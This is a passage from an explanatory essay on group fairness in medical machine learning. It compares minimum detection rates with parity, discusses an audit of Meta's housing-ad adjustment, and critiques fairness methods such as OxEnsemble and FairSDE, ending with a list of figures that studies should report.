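Their alternative is a minimum rate for every group. The ordinary screening model finds 94% of ill older people and 60% of ill younger people. A minimum of 80% would require it to find four more ill younger people, without requiring it to find fewer older ones. The odds model finds 80% of the ill people in each group, so it meets the minimum, but it misses seven older people whom the ordinary model finds.

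A model can reach any minimum true positive rate by flagging everybody, so a rule that sets a minimum also needs to limit false alarms. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) warns that if a rule instead requires the same share of each group to be above a threshold, a system can comply by lowering that share in every group. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) proposes keeping equality as a goal but adding a baseline for each group, so that a system can't reach equality by making the better-off group worse off.

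### The case for parity

Parity has a stronger justification when one group can gain only if another loses. Suppose an intensive-care unit has 30 free beds for equal numbers of equally ill younger and older patients, and a model assigns 20 to the younger patients and 10 to the older ones. Assigning 15 to each group takes five beds from younger patients and gives them to older ones.

Mittelstadt and colleagues accept this reasoning for scarce goods, such as funding for men's and women's college sports. They reject it for accuracy in cancer screening, because detecting one patient's tumour doesn't prevent the model from detecting another's. But they also mention health authorities that can screen only a fixed share of the population. Under that limit, flagging more people in one group means flagging fewer in another.

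Making groups' shares more equal can reduce the total they share, even when the budget is fixed. Under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta adjusts the delivery of housing ads so that the people who see them match the eligible audience by race and gender. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran 36 pairs of identical ads, with the adjustment applied to one ad in each pair. In all 18 pairs that tested race, the racial mismatch was above 10% without the adjustment and below 10% with it. But the adjusted ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average for the same budget. For one hair-product ad, the adjustment reduced exposure for both of the groups compared in four of six pairs.

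The two ads in a pair went to separate audiences, so competition from other advertisers could explain some of the individual differences. Imana and colleagues found that dividing an ad's budget between groups reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, so the loss was avoidable.

Another defence of parity treats unequal treatment as a wrong in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes comparative complaints from non-comparative ones. A patient whose tumour a model missed has a non-comparative complaint. If the model misses more tumours in people of that patient's race than in others, the patient also has a comparative complaint, even if the model outperforms doctors for everyone. Kuppler and colleagues, whom Mittelstadt and colleagues cite as defenders of strict equality, see no adequate justification for distributing prediction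 errors unequally.

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman (2020) takes a more moderate position in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, arguing that the ratio of false positives to false negatives should be similar across groups, and that a difference is a reason to suspect unfairness but is not itself unfair. The odds model raises false alarms for 5 older people and misses 10, but raises false alarms for 8 younger people and misses 4. On Hellman's view, this difference would prompt an investigation even though the model satisfies equalised odds.

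Mittelstadt and colleagues also support using gaps as a warning. If a gap results from poor data or unequal access to care, a hospital that closes it by making the model worse loses the warning without fixing the cause.

### Gaps that cancel out

Some measures show no gap even when one group is clearly worse off. Suppose a model scores patients from 0 to 100, and half of each age group is ill. Among older patients, scores are spread evenly from 40 to 100 for those who are ill and from 10 to 70 for those who are healthy. Both ranges are 10 points lower for younger patients. The model flags everyone who scores 50 or more.

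| Group | AUC | Error rate | Ill people missed | Healthy people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 0.875 | 25% | 17% | 33% |
| Younger | 0.875 | 25% | 33% | 17% |

The groups have the same AUC and the same error rate, but the model misses twice as many ill younger people. Kurian and colleagues address this problem in *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification*. They cite chest X-ray studies in which AUC was similar for Black and white patients, but at a shared threshold the models missed more illness in Black patients and raised more false alarms for white patients.

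In each batch, the paper's training method finds the age, race or sex group whose ill patients have the lowest average predicted risk, and adds a penalty if those patients don't score clearly above the healthy patients in the batch. It also finds the group whose healthy patients have the highest predicted risk, and adds a penalty if they don't score clearly below the ill patients. The table shows the paper's disparity measure, averaged over age, race and sex, and the change in overall AUC relative to ordinary training.

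| Method | Eye scans: disparity | Eye scans: AUC change | X-rays: disparity | X-rays: AUC change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.354 | – | 0.254 | – |
| Gradient reversal | 0.290 | −0.008 | 0.154 | −0.010 |
| Group DRO | 0.323 | −0.011 | 0.163 | −0.008 |
| Kurian and colleagues | 0.226 | −0.006 | 0.127 | −0.007 |

All three methods reduced disparity with a small drop in AUC, and the new one reduced it most. But we can't tell from these figures which groups gained. To calculate disparity, Kurian and colleagues divide the lowest group's true positive rate by the highest group's, do the same for false positive rates, average the two ratios and subtract the result from 1. If true positive rates fell from 90% and 60% to 60% and 54%, their ratio would rise from 0.67 to 0.90, and disparity would fall even though both groups were worse off. Disparity can also rise when nobody is worse off,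 for example if one group's false positive rate falls from 8% to 4% while another's stays at 10%. The tables don't give the rates for each group, so they don't support the paper's suggestion that the method avoids helping one group by harming another.

### Methods that try to avoid harm

In *OxEnsemble*, Rystrøm, Fu and Russell (2025) build minimum detection rates into a method for small medical data sets. They train 21 classifiers that share one encoder and whose majority vote decides the prediction. They train each classifier on a different part of the data and use the rest to adjust it until it detects at least a set share of the ill people in every group.

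Voting helps only if the individual classifiers are right often enough. If three classifiers make independent errors and each finds 70% of a group's ill patients, a majority vote finds 78%, but if each finds 40%, the vote finds only 35%. Rystrøm and colleagues therefore require at least 50%. Classifiers trained on overlapping data tend to make the same mistakes, so voting helps less in practice than in this calculation.

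Each method's score is its best accuracy at minimum true positive rates from 50% to 100%, averaged over that range. On the skin photographs in Fitzpatrick17k, the proposed method scored 67.7%, compared with 57.0% for an ordinary ensemble and 51.3% for a single ordinary model. On HAM10000, the scores were 71.1%, 69.8% and 65.7%, in the same order. The proposed method still got about three in ten predictions wrong. With that many errors, most must be false alarms when few patients are ill.

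It is also harder to verify that a model meets a minimum level of performance for a small group. With 60 ill patients for adjusting the model and another 60 for testing it, their formula requires a true positive rate of 84% on the first sample to give 95% confidence that the rate on the second will be at least 70%.

*Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts*, by Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), does the opposite of alignment. Its method, FairSDE, trains the encoder to make groups easier to tell apart and gives each group its own classifier. It uses a group's classifier only if that classifier beats the ordinary model on validation data. The finished system therefore needs each patient's group as an input. The table shows the worst-served group's AUC in percent, followed by the gap in points.

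| Data and groups | Ordinary | Adversarial | Group DRO | FairSDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, sex | 82.78 / 2.76 | 82.93 / 1.67 | 83.42 / 2.17 | 83.48 / 2.65 |
| Skin, age | 75.13 / 13.05 | 72.88 / 15.26 | 74.48 / 12.23 | 76.03 / 12.17 |
| X-ray, sex | 81.53 / 1.54 | 79.42 / 1.34 | 81.43 / 1.33 | 81.92 / 1.33 |
| X-ray, race | 81.70 / 0.44 | 81.27 / 0.20 | 81.39 / 0.25 | 82.17 / 0.26 |
| Eye, sex | 80.54 / 2.36 | 81.77 / 1.42 | 80.66 / 2.15 | 81.20 / 1.81 |
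| Eye, race | 78.13 / 6.58 | 78.25 / 6.66 | 78.83 / 6.28 | 78.61 / 6.12 |

Group DRO narrowed the gap in all six comparisons, but the worst-served group's score fell in three of them. The adversarial method narrowed the gap in four, and the worst-served group's score fell in two of those. FairSDE raised the worst-served group's score in every comparison, by 0.4 to 0.9 points. These gains are small and averaged over three runs, and the check against harm works only if new patients resemble those in the validation data.

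FairSDE also guarantees only that it will do no worse than the ordinary model. One of its two selection rules is designed to minimise the gap. In one run on the eye data, this rule kept the ordinary model for the better-served group, with an AUC of 82.0%, although the group's own classifier would have reached 83.1%. The gap was 0.15 points instead of 0.95 only because the better-served group did not get the better classifier.

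### What a study should report

Readers can tell a gain from a loss if a study reports these figures for both the new model and an ordinary model tuned with equal care.

| Figure | What it helps a reader check |
|---|---|
| True and false positive rates for each group | Who gained, who lost, and by which kind of error |
| The decision threshold and how the researchers chose it | Whether the new model simply flags more or fewer people |
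| True positive rates with each group's false positive rate held fixed | Whether moving the ordinary model's threshold would have worked as well |
| The total number of people flagged | Whether the gain requires more scans, beds or staff |
| The number of ill and healthy people in each group | How much of the change could be chance |

The study should also count the people whose result changed. Suppose a group has 200 ill patients, of whom the ordinary model finds 120 and the new model finds 132. The gain is 6 percentage points, but the margin of error calculated from those totals alone is about 9 points either way. If the study also reports that the new model found 20 patients the ordinary model missed and missed 8 the ordinary model found, the margin shrinks to about 5 points, which is enough to conclude that the group probably gained.
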